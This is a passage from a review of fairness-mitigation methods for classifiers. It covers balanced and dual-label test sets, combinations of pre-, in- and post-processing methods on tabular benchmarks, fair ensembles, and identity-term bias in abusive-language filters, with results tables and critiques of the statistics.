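
The fairness score compares how often the classifier is right about each group. For each label, such as "sad", Kuzmin and colleagues calculate the gap between the two groups' true positive rates. They then subtract the root mean square of these gaps from 100, so a score of 100 means no gap. The table gives accuracy followed by fairness.

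| Method | Moji, imbalanced | Moji, balanced | Bios, imbalanced | Bios, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.5 / 62.8 | 72.5 / 64.5 | 89.7 / 90.5 | 89.1 / 90.5 |
| Reweighting by group and label | 79.0 / 86.1 | 76.3 / 86.1 | 89.5 / 92.6 | 89.2 / 92.5 |
| Resampling within labels | 78.6 / 86.0 | 76.4 / 86.7 | 88.9 / 93.4 | 88.7 / 93.4 |
| Adversary | 77.9 / 87.4 | 76.3 / 87.0 | 89.4 / 92.9 | 89.3 / 92.8 |
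| Several adversaries | 78.3 / 87.1 | 76.3 / 87.3 | 89.4 / 92.7 | 89.1 / 93.1 |
| Penalty on gaps in the loss | 78.5 / 84.6 | 76.9 / 84.8 | 89.0 / 91.8 | 88.7 / 93.0 |
| Adaptive batch sampling | 75.6 / 81.4 | 72.9 / 85.2 | 89.2 / 90.9 | 88.3 / 90.5 |
| Null-space projection | 72.6 / 74.3 | 64.3 / 78.4 | 89.5 / 91.0 | 88.9 / 90.7 |

Every method improved fairness and lowered accuracy on the imbalanced version of Moji. Five of the seven methods lowered accuracy by about four points on that version but raised it by about four points on the balanced one. The baseline was ten points less accurate on the balanced version, which shows how heavily it relied on dialect.

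The formula closely reproduces these results. On the balanced version, the baseline correctly classified 92.4% of sad tweets in Standard American English and 86.8% of happy ones in African American English, so a₁ is 89.6%. It correctly classified only 62.5% of happy tweets in Standard American English and 48.5% of sad ones in African American English, so a₂ is about 55.5%. For the reweighted model, a₁ is 80.8% and a₂ is 71.8%. With q = 0.8, the formula gives 82.8% for the baseline and 79.0% for the reweighted model, against measured accuracies of 82.5% and 79.0%. The two models would be equally accurate if dialect predicted the correct label for about 65% of tweets.

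Kuzmin and colleagues explain the reversal with a similar calculation for two groups. If a method lowers one group's true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.7 and raises the other's from 0.2 to 0.5, accuracy stays the same only when the test set has three times as many positive examples from the first group as from the second. If the ratio is higher, the method appears to reduce accuracy.

The fairness scores changed much less than accuracy between the two versions of Moji, by less than two points for the baseline and for the five methods that gained accuracy. This is because the score is calculated from separate results for each combination of group and label, so the number of examples in each combination doesn't affect it. Demographic parity does depend on the proportions of these combinations. With the baseline's rates above, the gap between the two groups' shares of tweets classified as happy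 would be 61 points on the imbalanced version and 34 on the balanced one.

Null-space projection, which removes information about the group from a trained model's internal representations, lost accuracy on both versions of Moji. On the balanced version, its a₁ was about 16 points below the baseline's and its a₂ was almost the same, yet its fairness score rose from 64.5 to 78.4. This is levelling down, and accuracy would not appear to improve under any choice of q. The results varied a great deal between the five training runs, so a repeat might turn out better or worse.

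The choice of test set mattered much less on Bios. The baseline lost only 0.6 points on the balanced version, probably because a biography contains enough information about someone's work that gender adds little. The methods lowered the score by 0.2 to 0.8 points on the imbalanced version. On the balanced one, their effects ranged from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 0.2. Balancing also changed the mix of professions, cutting nurses from 9.4% of the test set to 2.6%, so gender doesn't explain all of the difference.

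Reweighting also made a model's uncertainty a worse guide to its likely mistakes on the imbalanced version of Moji, but a better guide on the balanced version. This matters if a company passes uncertain cases to human reviewers.

### Test sets with less biased labels

Resampling the test set cannot help if the labels themselves are wrong. Another method is to keep the same people in the test set and replace their labels with less biased ones. This requires a dual-label dataset, which has both kinds of label for every person, and few such datasets exist.

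In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) made a dataset with both biased and fair labels from data about students, including their study habits, free time and exam results. They asked people to predict each student's result from limited information, expecting these people to underestimate boys. The predictions serve as the biased labels and the actual results as the fair ones. Lenders and Calders assume that the exam was fair because every student had a chance to show what they could do, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets that chance.

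In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used these data, which cover 856 students, to compare mitigation methods at various strengths. They trained the models on the human predictions and measured accuracy against both the predictions and the exam results. Fairer models were less accurate on the predictions but more accurate on the exam results. Methods with a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the predictions did worse on the exam results, so a developer who had only the biased predictions could have picked the wrong method.

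Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, found a similar reversal on the same data. Their method builds a model of the bias into training, such as the probability that a labeller predicts failure for a boy who passed. It had a higher F1 score than the standard mitigation methods they tried when tested on the exam results, but those methods appeared better when tested on the biased labels. The researchers assumed that they knew the probabilities, but a developer would have to estimate them from people with both kinds of label.

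This is a narrow basis for general conclusions. Only 149 of the students failed, so a test set with a fifth of the students includes about 30 who failed. Adriaensen and colleagues also note that the labellers had been primed to be biased, and ordinary prejudice may produce a different pattern of errors.

Legast and colleagues worked around the shortage of dual-label data by adding the bias themselves. They started from student records in which men and women passed at almost the same rate, and assumed those results were fair. In an experiment on an online science course, they lowered the men's scores before applying the pass mark. They trained models on the altered records with eight mitigation methods, then tested each model on both the altered and the original records.

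The two methods that did best on the original records looked poor on the altered ones. Both change the model's least certain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Deleting the sex column looked good on the altered records but greatly reduced accuracy on the original ones.

In another experiment, Legast and colleagues removed some of the men who had passed and some of the women who had failed. When they tested on the remaining records, reweighing seemed to lower accuracy without improving demographic parity. On the full records, it improved both. The biased test set therefore distorted the fairness measure as well as accuracy. They did not combine pre-processing and post-processing methods, so their experiments do not show whether the rankings of combinations reverse in the same way.

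Some methods perform poorly even when the test data are less biased. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, added bias to the training data but not to the test data, and found that many standard methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias increased. Reweighing was one of the few that did not. An ordinary model trained on the right data often beat most of the mitigation methods trained on biased data.

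### Whom the test set represents

Accuracy on an artificial test set may not apply to any real population. Nothing suggests that exactly half of the tweets in each dialect are sad, or that the true figures are 80% and 20%. Kuzmin and colleagues constructed the imbalanced test set for Moji because the original was balanced. To choose between the baseline and the reweighted model, a developer would need to know whether guessing a tweet's sentiment from its dialect would be right for more or less than 65% of the tweets the classifier will handle.

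A method can also gain accuracy mainly because it was designed for the test set. Reweighting by group and label makes the four kinds of tweet count equally in training, and the balanced Moji test set contains them in equal numbers, so a gain in accuracy is expected. Training with an adversary doesn't aim for any particular mix but produced the same gain of 3.8 points, which is somewhat better evidence that removing the shortcut helped. The tests by Legast and colleagues have a similar weakness. They found that deleting the column for sex did well in most tests, and they attribute this to sex having almost nothing to do with passing in the original records.

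The advantage of an out-of-distribution test set shrinks further if developers tune their models on similar data. Kuzmin and colleagues chose the settings for each test using validation data with the same mix of examples as the test set. This made little difference for the models in the table, which ended up with nearly the same settings both times. But for a smaller model, also tested on Moji, they chose a learning rate 30 times as high for the balanced version as for the imbalanced one. With null-space projection, that model's fairness score was 62.2 on the imbalanced version and 86.6 on the balanced one, while accuracy fell from 82.3% to 68.4%. A different mix of examples has almost no effect on this fairness score, so most of its rise must have come from retraining with other settings. After such tuning, the balanced test set is effectively in-distribution, and a developer needs a differently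 built test set to find out whether the improvement carries over.

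## Experiments that try every combination on tabular data

In theory, a second mitigation method adds little if it corrects the same fault as the first, and more if it corrects a different one. One way to check this is to run every combination on the same data and compare the results. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) did this in *Cascaded Debiasing* with tabular data, which have a row for each person and a column for each fact about them.

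### Nine methods, sixty configurations

All nine methods came from AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM.

| Method | Stage | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized preprocessing (OP) | Pre | Alters records to reduce group differences, with a limit on the distortion |
| Disparate impact remover (DIR) | Pre | Edits features so they no longer reveal the group, but keeps the order of people within each group |
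| Prejudice remover (PR) | In | Penalises predictions that depend on the protected attribute |
| Gerry fair classifier (GFC) | In | Trains a learner against an auditor that looks for unfair treatment |
| Exponentiated gradient (EGR) | In | Solves a series of reweighted training problems and picks at random among the resulting models |
| Grid search (GSR) | In | Solves similar problems but keeps one model |
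| Equalized odds (EOP) | Post | Changes some predictions at random to equalise error rates |
| Calibrated equalized odds (CEOP) | Post | Pursues a looser version of that goal using calibrated scores |
| Reject option (ROC) | Post | Decides uncertain cases in favour of the unprivileged group and against the privileged one |

Each configuration used at most one method per stage, and the methods ran in sequence. Counting "none" as an option at each stage, there were 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 configurations: the baseline, nine single methods, 26 pairs and 24 triples. The classifier was always logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Every method ran with its default settings.

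The four datasets are standard in this field. Adult has 45,222 census records, which are used to predict high income. Its protected attribute is sex. COMPAS covers 6,167 criminal defendants, and its protected attribute is race. German Credit (1,000 borrowers) and Bank Marketing (30,488 clients of a Portuguese bank) both use age as the protected attribute. Ghai and colleagues trained on a random 70% of each dataset, tested on the other 30%, and repeated this with three different splits.

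They measured accuracy, F1 and nine fairness metrics. Seven are gaps between groups in accuracy, F1, false positive rate, false negative rate, the share of people given a positive prediction, and the shares of positive and of negative predictions that are wrong. The other two concern individuals. Consistency measures how much similar people get the same prediction, and the Theil index measures how unequally the classifier treats people overall.

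### More methods, smaller gaps, more mistakes

The gaps between groups were below 0.01 in 2% of cases without mitigation and in 12% of cases with three methods. Combining three methods therefore came close to equality more often, but still left a gap of a percentage point or more in most cases.

Ghai and colleagues averaged the results of all configurations that used the same number of methods, separately for each dataset and measure, and counted how often one average beat another. On fairness, one, two or three methods usually beat the baseline. Two methods beat one in 56% of comparisons, but three beat two only half the time. On accuracy and F1, three methods did worse than two 75% of the time. They suggest that developers typically stop at two methods and add a third only in specific contexts.

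These percentages are less reliable than they sound, because they come from few comparisons. Nine fairness measures on four datasets give 36 comparisons, and combining three methods beat combining two in 18 of them. Two performance measures on the same datasets give only eight comparisons, so "75% of the time" means six. Many of the comparisons are also not independent, because most of the measures are calculated from the same confusion matrices.

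A count also leaves out the size of each difference, as Ghai and colleagues acknowledge. Three methods could have narrowed the gap a lot in 18 comparisons and widened it slightly in the other 18, and the result would still be 50%. The measures of individual fairness also gave mixed results, since consistency improved slightly with more methods but the Theil index got worse.

### What happened to each group

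Combining three methods lowered F1 from 69% without mitigation to 61% for the privileged groups (men, white defendants and older people), and from 63% to 49% for the unprivileged groups. The gap in F1 doubled from 6 points to 12, while other gaps shrank. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for both groups, so the accuracy gap stayed at about 3 points.

Part of the reason is that the methods raised the share of unprivileged people with a favourable prediction from 34% to 44%, and some of these predictions were wrong. The methods tended to raise the false positive rate for the unprivileged groups and the false negative rate for the privileged ones. A mistaken favourable prediction can hurt the person who gets it. For example, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) argue in *The more the merrier* that a loan default does more harm to the borrower than to the bank.

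With two methods, the gap in favourable predictions fell from 12 points to 5. Ghai and colleagues therefore recommend two methods where equal shares are the priority. The overall share of favourable predictions was 1 point above the baseline with one method, 2 points with two and 7 points with three. A bank might be able to approve more loans, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs can't hire more people.

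The results for false negatives on Adult show how a gap can close without helping anyone much. A false negative here is a person with a high income whom the classifier marks as having a low one. Ghai and colleagues looked at 13 configurations that narrowed the gap in this error between men and women:

- Three lowered the rate for both sexes.
- Five lowered it for women and raised it for men.
- The other five did not lower it for women at all.

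Ten of the 13 therefore raised the rate for at least one sex, which is at least partly levelling down. A developer who looked only at the gap would count all 13 as successes.

Ghai and colleagues describe two ways to judge such results. If the recorded labels are right, many of these configurations are counterproductive, because they make more mistakes about the people they are meant to help. If the labels reflect past discrimination, a lower F1 score matters less, and more equal shares may be worth the loss. Their experiment can't show which view is right, because the test labels come from the same records as the training labels.

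### How one swap changes the ranking

The researchers also ranked all 60 configurations on each measure and published the top ten and bottom ten. OP + GFC + ROC appeared in the top ten more often than any other configuration. OP + GFC + EOP, which differs only in the last step, appeared most often in the bottom ten.

| Measure | OP + GFC + ROC | OP + GFC + EOP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | middle | 56th |
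| F1 | middle | 52nd |
| Consistency | 1st | 60th |
| Theil index | middle | 57th |
| Gap in false positive rate | 2nd | 5th |
| Gap in false negative rate | 6th | 1st |
| Demographic parity difference | 5th | 1st |
| Gap in wrong positive predictions | middle | 59th |
| Gap in wrong negative predictions | 8th | middle |
| Gap in accuracy | 57th | middle |

("Middle" means 11th to 50th.)

Ghai and colleagues conclude that changing one method can turn one of the best combinations into one of the worst, which is true if every measure counts equally. But the combination they count among the worst ranked first on demographic parity and on the gap in false negatives, so a developer with either goal might prefer it. It ranked last on consistency, probably because EOP changes some predictions at random, so two nearly identical people can get different decisions. Nine of the ten configurations with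 the lowest consistency included EOP.

DIR + EGR + ROC looks like the opposite case, ranking first on F1 and fourth on accuracy even though it used three methods. Its F1 was only about 0.3% above the baseline's, which is too little to call an improvement, but the result shows that a chain of three need not perform badly. Its effect on fairness is less clear, since it ranked first on the Theil index but outside the top ten on all six group gaps in the table. A chain that changes few predictions will also keep most of the baseline's accuracy, so a high F1 isn't evidence that a combination reduces bias.

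Some configurations were less fair than no mitigation. CEOP on its own ranked last on demographic parity and on the gaps in both error rates. The ten configurations with the largest gaps in false negatives all included CEOP.

### What the averages hide

When Ghai and colleagues compare one, two and three methods, they also compare different mixes of methods, because their design requires every combination of three to include a method from each stage.

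| | One method | Two methods | Three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of configurations | 9 | 26 | 24 |
| Share with any post-processing | 33% | 69% | 100% |
| Share with CEOP | 11% | 23% | 33% |
| Share with GFC | 11% | 19% | 25% |

GFC was in nine of the ten configurations with the lowest F1. Larger combinations include GFC more often, which would lower their average F1 even if combining methods did no harm. They also include CEOP more often, which could hide some of the benefit of combining because CEOP widened several of the gaps.

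The stage at which a method is applied can matter too. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested single methods on synthetic tables made with privacy-protecting noise. Pre-processing could reduce gaps substantially but usually lowered performance, in-processing preserved performance but narrowed gaps less, and post-processing had the best overall trade-off. If the stages differ like this on ordinary data, some of the apparent effect of adding a third method may come from the post-processing that every three-method combination includes. A cleaner test would compare each combination with its own parts.

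Ghai and colleagues also calculated the correlation between F1 and unfairness across configurations and splits. A positive correlation means that models with higher F1 tend to be less fair. When unfairness was measured by the demographic parity difference, the correlation was 0.68 with no mitigation, 0.26 with one method, 0.11 with two and −0.06 with three. They interpret the decline as a sign that with more methods, a developer is more likely to find a configuration with both a high F1 and a small demographic parity difference.

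The decline does show that among the larger combinations, a high F1 no longer went with a large gap. But the correlation depends only on how the models rank, not on how good they are, and it can fall when everything gets worse. In a made-up example, four models have the following results before and after a useless mitigation method:

| Gap, before and after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
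| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The rank correlation falls from 1 to −0.8, although no gap has narrowed and every model has a lower F1. Average F1 also fell in the real experiment, so the correlation isn't evidence that combinations reduce bias with little loss of F1.

The starting value of 0.68 is also weak evidence. It comes from only 12 points, one baseline model for each of three splits of four datasets. Points from the same dataset are likely to be close together, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between datasets. It could be high just because the datasets with the highest F1 also have the largest gaps, which would be little evidence of what a developer would give up by making a particular model fairer.

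Another limitation is that Ghai and colleagues used default settings. When a combination did badly, the methods may have conflicted, or one may have been too strong. Methods also need compatible goals. For example, when grid search is followed by a reject option step that aims for equal shares of favourable predictions, Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, advise setting grid search to demographic parity rather than equalized odds. Tuning the methods together might give better results than Ghai and colleagues got.

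Three splits are also few for measuring small gaps. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles* that fairness results vary more between splits than accuracy does because there is usually less training data for underrepresented groups. The German Credit test set has 300 people. If 50 of them belong to the younger group, one changed prediction moves that group's share of favorable predictions by 0.02, so whether a gap falls below 0.01 is partly luck.

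Ghai and colleagues also had trouble running OP on Bank Marketing, and 20 of the 60 configurations include OP. If those results are missing, the rankings compare averages over three datasets with averages over four.

Finally, every test used data from the same distribution as the training data, so some of the fall in F1 could disappear on other test data, as the loss of accuracy did on the balanced set of tweets. The experiment shows what can happen with untuned methods on familiar datasets, but it doesn't establish how many methods a developer should use.

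### Whether a chain beats its parts

The use of only one type of model is the easiest of these limitations to check. Nagireddy and colleagues ran nine chains on seven datasets with six types of model, including decision trees and neural networks. They mainly report results for XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees and usually performed best. The other models behaved similarly, though the effects varied in size.

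Their main measure was disparate impact, the unprivileged group's share of favourable predictions divided by the privileged group's. A value of 1 means equal shares, and 0.8 is a common minimum. The effect of a second method depended largely on how much of the gap the first had left:

- On some datasets, the baseline was below 0.6 and pre-processing still left the model below 0.8. Adding the reject option helped every time. Adding an in-processing method to reweighing did not, and nor did group thresholds.
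- On others, the baseline was also below 0.6 but pre-processing brought the model close to 1. A second method then often overcorrected and left a substantial gap against the privileged group.
- Where the baseline was above 0.6, pre-processing usually worked well and further methods typically had little effect.

This fits the prediction that a second method with the same target is often redundant. It also suggests that measuring the gap again after each step is a more useful rule for developers than using a fixed number of methods. But without pre-processing, the size of the gap was not a reliable guide. Grid search followed by the reject option improved fairness on German Credit, Adult and a set of mortgage applications. It overcorrected severely on Bank Marketing and a dataset about access to bank accounts in Africa, even though the baseline on the African dataset was quite unfair.

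Nagireddy and colleagues found that explanations of the model's predictions became less faithful as they chained more methods together, a problem that accuracy and F1 don't measure. They used a standard tool to estimate which features had influenced individual predictions, then checked whether removing those features changed the model's performance. Less faithful explanations could matter to a lender that has to give reasons for its refusals.

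Effect sizes are available from a much smaller experiment. In *Analyzing Fairness of Classification Machine Learning Model with Structured Dataset*, Rashed, Kallich and Eltayeb (2024) tried four methods from Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit, alone and in pairs, on the Adult dataset.

| Method or pair | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Correlation remover (pre) | 0.86 | 0.22 |
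| Exponentiated gradient (in) | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Grid search (in) | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Group thresholds (post) | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Correlation remover + exponentiated gradient | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Correlation remover + grid search | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Correlation remover + group thresholds | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Exponentiated gradient + grid search | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Exponentiated gradient + group thresholds | 0.85 | 0.04 |
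| Grid search + group thresholds | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Exponentiated gradient removed most of the gap on its own and lowered accuracy by about a point. The best pair only reduced the remaining gap from 0.05 to 0.04, a difference that could easily disappear with another random split. Adding exponentiated gradient before the group thresholds raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.85, so a developer who had started with thresholds would have seen a clear benefit. Whether a combination looks worthwhile depends on which single method it is compared with.

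The correlation remover and grid search each narrowed the gap when used alone, but together they widened it from 0.30 to 0.50 and cut accuracy to 0.64. With one dataset and a single 80:20 split, it's hard to know whether the two methods conflict or something went wrong in that run.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues found similar extremes in credit scoring, where a pair of methods could be more accurate or less accurate than either method alone. They took eight methods with fixed settings and tested every pair from different stages on simulated borrowers and on German Credit. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, accuracy was 61% with a prejudice penalty, 64% with the reject option, and 67% with both. Platt scaling, which converts the outputs into probabilities separately for each group, was 49% accurate alone and 37% accurate when applied after the prejudice penalty. The method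 applied last tended to have the most influence on the result, especially if it was a post-processing method.

Some of the successes may be less impressive than they look. The most accurate pair on German Credit reached 70%, but 30% of the borrowers in the data defaulted, so a model that approved everyone would also be 70% accurate. In one of the simulations, two methods that were 66% and 77% accurate alone reached 83% together, with no measured gap in error rates. In the paper, 17% of the simulated borrowers defaulted, so approving everyone would produce the same figures. The pair may have learned something more useful, but these two measures can't distinguish it from a model that approves everyone.

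The fairness measure also has a weakness. As the paper defines it, the measure adds the group difference in false positive rates to the group difference in false negative rates, then takes the absolute value of the sum. If one group's false positive rate is 20 points higher and its false negative rate is 20 points lower, the differences cancel and the measure is zero. This pattern is common because a classifier that favours a group tends to raise that group's false positive rate and lower its false negative rate. The near-zero gaps in the simulations are therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

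The same study also merges protected attributes, using rules called AND, OR and XOR, so that a method designed for one attribute can handle two. With age and sex, OR treats people as disadvantaged if they are young or female, AND if they are both, and XOR if they are only one of the two. On German Credit, the choice of rule could matter as much as the choice of methods. For an adversary followed by Platt scaling, OR improved accuracy by around 40%, whereas AND lowered it by nearly 30%. OR gave the most consistent results overall, but it groups young women with older women and young men, so it may miss discrimination specific to young women.

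*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* reports a June 2026 experiment that applied in-processing and then post-processing, both with the same target. Their effects did not add together, and the combined results mostly fell between those of the two methods used alone. The researchers used a Brazilian exam dataset and US census income data, each with at least four possible outcomes. They switched methods once the demographic parity gap fell below 0.10 or 0.05. In separate runs for equalized odds, the cut-offs were between 0.10 and 0.20.

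The researchers explain the result by saying that in-processing corrects what the model learns, while post-processing adjusts only its outputs. This doesn't fully account for the result, since two methods that act in different places could in principle complement each other. A simpler explanation is that both methods have the same target. The experiment's design may also have contributed, because training stopped once the gap reached the cut-off and the first method never ran at full strength. Combining two half-applied corrections could well produce a result in between.

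### Mixing methods in an ensemble

Chaining is not the only way to combine methods. In *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles* (2023), Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues put eight mitigation methods inside four kinds of ensemble and tested them on 13 datasets, with between 118 and 48,842 rows. The ensembles work as follows:

- Bagging trains copies of a model on random subsets of the data and merges their predictions.
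- Boosting trains models one after another, with each concentrating on the cases that earlier ones got wrong.
- Voting trains different kinds of model and takes the most common answer.
- Stacking also trains different models, but a final model learns how to turn their answers into one decision.

For each dataset, the researchers first picked the pre-processing method and the in-processing method that worked best without an ensemble. They used only one post-processing method, calibrated equalized odds, because the others didn't produce the probabilities that some ensembles need. They then tested the methods within ensembles, using five rounds of three-fold cross-validation, in which each third of the data serves once as the test set.

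The next table gives average fairness, based on disparate impact, followed by average F1. The researchers rescaled both measures within each dataset from 0 (the worst result) to 1 (the best), so the numbers are relative scores rather than actual ratios or F1 values.

| Ensemble | No mitigation | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.63 |
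| Bagging | 0.31 / 0.93 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.65 |
| Boosting | 0.33 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.41 / 0.63 |
| Voting | 0.29 / 0.77 | 0.51 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.58 |
| Stacking | 0.39 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.66 |

Ensembles generally made the classifiers slightly less fair on average, but they often made fairness more stable. For example, adding bagging to in-processing lowered the fairness score from 0.87 to 0.80 but raised the F1 score from 0.51 to 0.61. Fairness also varied less between test folds, with the rescaled variation falling from 0.44 to 0.28. A developer might accept slightly lower average fairness to reduce the risk that a model that looked fair in testing turns out unfair in use.

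Voting shows the effect of combining different mitigation methods, whereas bagging and boosting repeat a single one. The in-processing vote combined four methods: the prejudice remover, the Gerry fair classifier, a classifier trained against an adversary, and one trained under a fairness constraint. The fairness score fell from 0.87 to 0.40, slightly below that of an unmitigated model without an ensemble, and the F1 score also fell.

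Much of this drop may come from how the comparison was set up. The researchers chose the single method for its results on each dataset, whereas the vote always included all four methods, even those that had done badly on that dataset. A vote among methods chosen the same way might have done better. But a developer who doesn't know which method suits the data can't rely on a vote to find out.

Stacking in the same column scored 0.44 for fairness and 0.67 for F1, close to an ordinary model with no mitigation. In some of these configurations the final model had no mitigation, so it could have relearned the bias from the original features or from differences between the other models' answers. The researchers left out configurations that mitigate at two levels, such as fair models inside an ensemble whose final decision is also corrected, although their library supports them.

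Feffer and colleagues also ran an automated search over all the methods, ensembles and settings for up to 20 hours per dataset, optimizing for both fairness and F1. On seven of the 13 datasets, including Adult, the search selected a single mitigation method with no ensemble.

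## Abusive-language classifiers tested on constructed sentences

The tabular datasets have a column for each person's sex, race or age. Collections of online comments rarely include information about who wrote them, so researchers who study abuse filters mostly compare how a filter performs on comments that mention different groups. Many write the test sentences themselves, as Dixon's team did.

### How an identity word becomes a sign of abuse

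Dixon and colleagues counted how often identity words appeared in the comments that Jigsaw used to train its Wikipedia filter. About 9.6% of the comments in their general test set were toxic. The shares in the last column follow from these counts if the same percentage of the training comments was toxic.

| Word | Toxic comments with the word | All comments with the word | Implied toxic share of the word's comments |
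|---|---|---|---|
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The imbalance did not affect every identity word, since comments containing "bisexual" were toxic less often than average. The estimates for rare words are rough because the original figures are rounded. A model also has few examples to correct a mistake about a rare word, such as "lesbian", which appeared in only about 50 of the 127,820 training comments.

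Because toxic comments also tended to be short, Dixon's team added harmless passages separately for each range of lengths, until the share of toxic comments containing a given word matched the share among all comments of that length.

Their template sentences are simple enough that nobody would dispute the labels. Half are toxic. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the identity word is, and "___ people are gross and universally terrible" is always toxic. The added passages raised AUC on these sentences from 0.952 to 0.960. On ordinary comments it fell from 0.960 to 0.959, averaged over ten training runs. This one method therefore narrowed the gaps with almost no loss in overall performance.

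### Equality differences and the three AUCs

The sum of differences in false alarm rates that Dixon's team used is called the false positive equality difference (FPED). The false negative equality difference (FNED) does the same for missed abuse:

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|, \qquad \text{FNED} = \sum_{t} |\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_t|$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates over the whole constructed test set, and FPR_t and FNR_t are the rates for sentences with identity word t. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of harmless sentences for each of three words, and the filter wrongly flags 5%, 10% and 30% of them, respectively. The overall rate is 15%, so the FPED is 10 + 5 + 15 = 30 percentage points, or 0.30. The FPED tends to grow with the number of words, so it is useful only for comparing filters tested on the same word list.

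Both measures also depend on the threshold. The usual choice is the equal error rate threshold, where the filter's false positive rate equals its false negative rate.

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) introduced bias measures that need no threshold. They divided the comments into those that mention a group and the rest, called the background. They calculated AUC three times, each time drawing the harmless and toxic comments from a different combination of these two sets.

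| Measure | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | From the group | From the group | The filter cannot tell abuse from harmless talk about this group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) | From the group | From the background | False alarms about the group |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) | From the background | From the group | Missed abuse of the group |

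One of their simulations resembles the one by Dixon's team and inflates the score of every comment about one group. The subgroup AUC is 1.0, but the BPSN AUC is only 0.76, which shows that the group's scores are too high.

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Jigsaw's Perspective service with a later one trained using Dixon's method. On the template sentences, BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". A value of 0.43 means that harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences without it more often than not.

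Some of the bias remained in the later version of the filter. Borkan's team also measured how often a harmless sentence with a given word scores higher than a harmless background sentence, which should be half the time. For "gay", their figures work out to 98% for the first version and 97% for the later one. The later version had lowered the scores enough to separate most of these sentences from toxic ones, but it still usually scored them higher than other harmless sentences.

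The improvement was less clear on real comments. Borkan and colleagues had people label 1.8 million comments for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the groups they mention, so the test also covered phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss. The later version did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, but much less changed across comments of all lengths. Even on short comments, it did not improve for Black or Asian people, and Jigsaw had not added any harmless passages for those groups. The researchers suggest the method may not have carried over to longer comments, though those comments also had less bias to remove. Template sentences are short, so tests that use them measure the filter on the length of text where the method worked best.

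### Three methods against gender bias

Park, Shin and Fung (2018) ran an early test of combined methods in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They trained sexism classifiers on about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. Other researchers had collected the tweets by searching for terms such as "feminazi", so words for women appeared often in sexist tweets and too rarely in harmless ones. A classifier trained on such data could mark "You are a good woman" as sexist.

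Park and colleagues tried three methods:

- **Debiased embeddings.** Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, learned from a large body of text. The researchers replaced the standard ones with a published version from which others had removed gender stereotypes.
- **Gender swap.** They added copies of the training tweets with male and female words exchanged, so that gender no longer predicted the label.
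- **Fine-tuning.** They first trained the model on 60,000 tweets labelled as abusive or not, a dataset that had produced much smaller gender gaps. They then replaced the model's final layer and continued training on the sexism tweets.

They applied these methods to three types of neural network. A CNN detects short patterns of words and keeps the strongest match for each. A GRU processes the tweet one word at a time and updates a memory. The third type, α-GRU, processes the tweet in both directions and learns which words to give the most weight.

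The constructed test set had 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender. Because each pair has one sentence for each gender, the overall error rate is exactly halfway between the male and female rates. The FPED therefore equals the gap between the two false positive rates. The CNN's starting value of 0.263 means its false positive rate was 26 percentage points higher for sentences about women.

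| Network and methods | AUC, original test | AUC, constructed test | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN**, baseline | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.305 | 0.263 |
| Embeddings | 0.902 | 0.627 | 0.333 | 0.337 |
| Swap | 0.898 | 0.676 | 0.164 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.896 | 0.650 | 0.302 | 0.240 |
| Embeddings + swap | 0.895 | 0.647 | 0.157 | 0.096 |
| Swap + fine-tuning | 0.889 | 0.671 | 0.163 | 0.122 |
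| All three | 0.884 | 0.703 | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| **GRU**, baseline | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| Embeddings | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.274 | 0.270 |
| Swap | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.241 | 0.181 |
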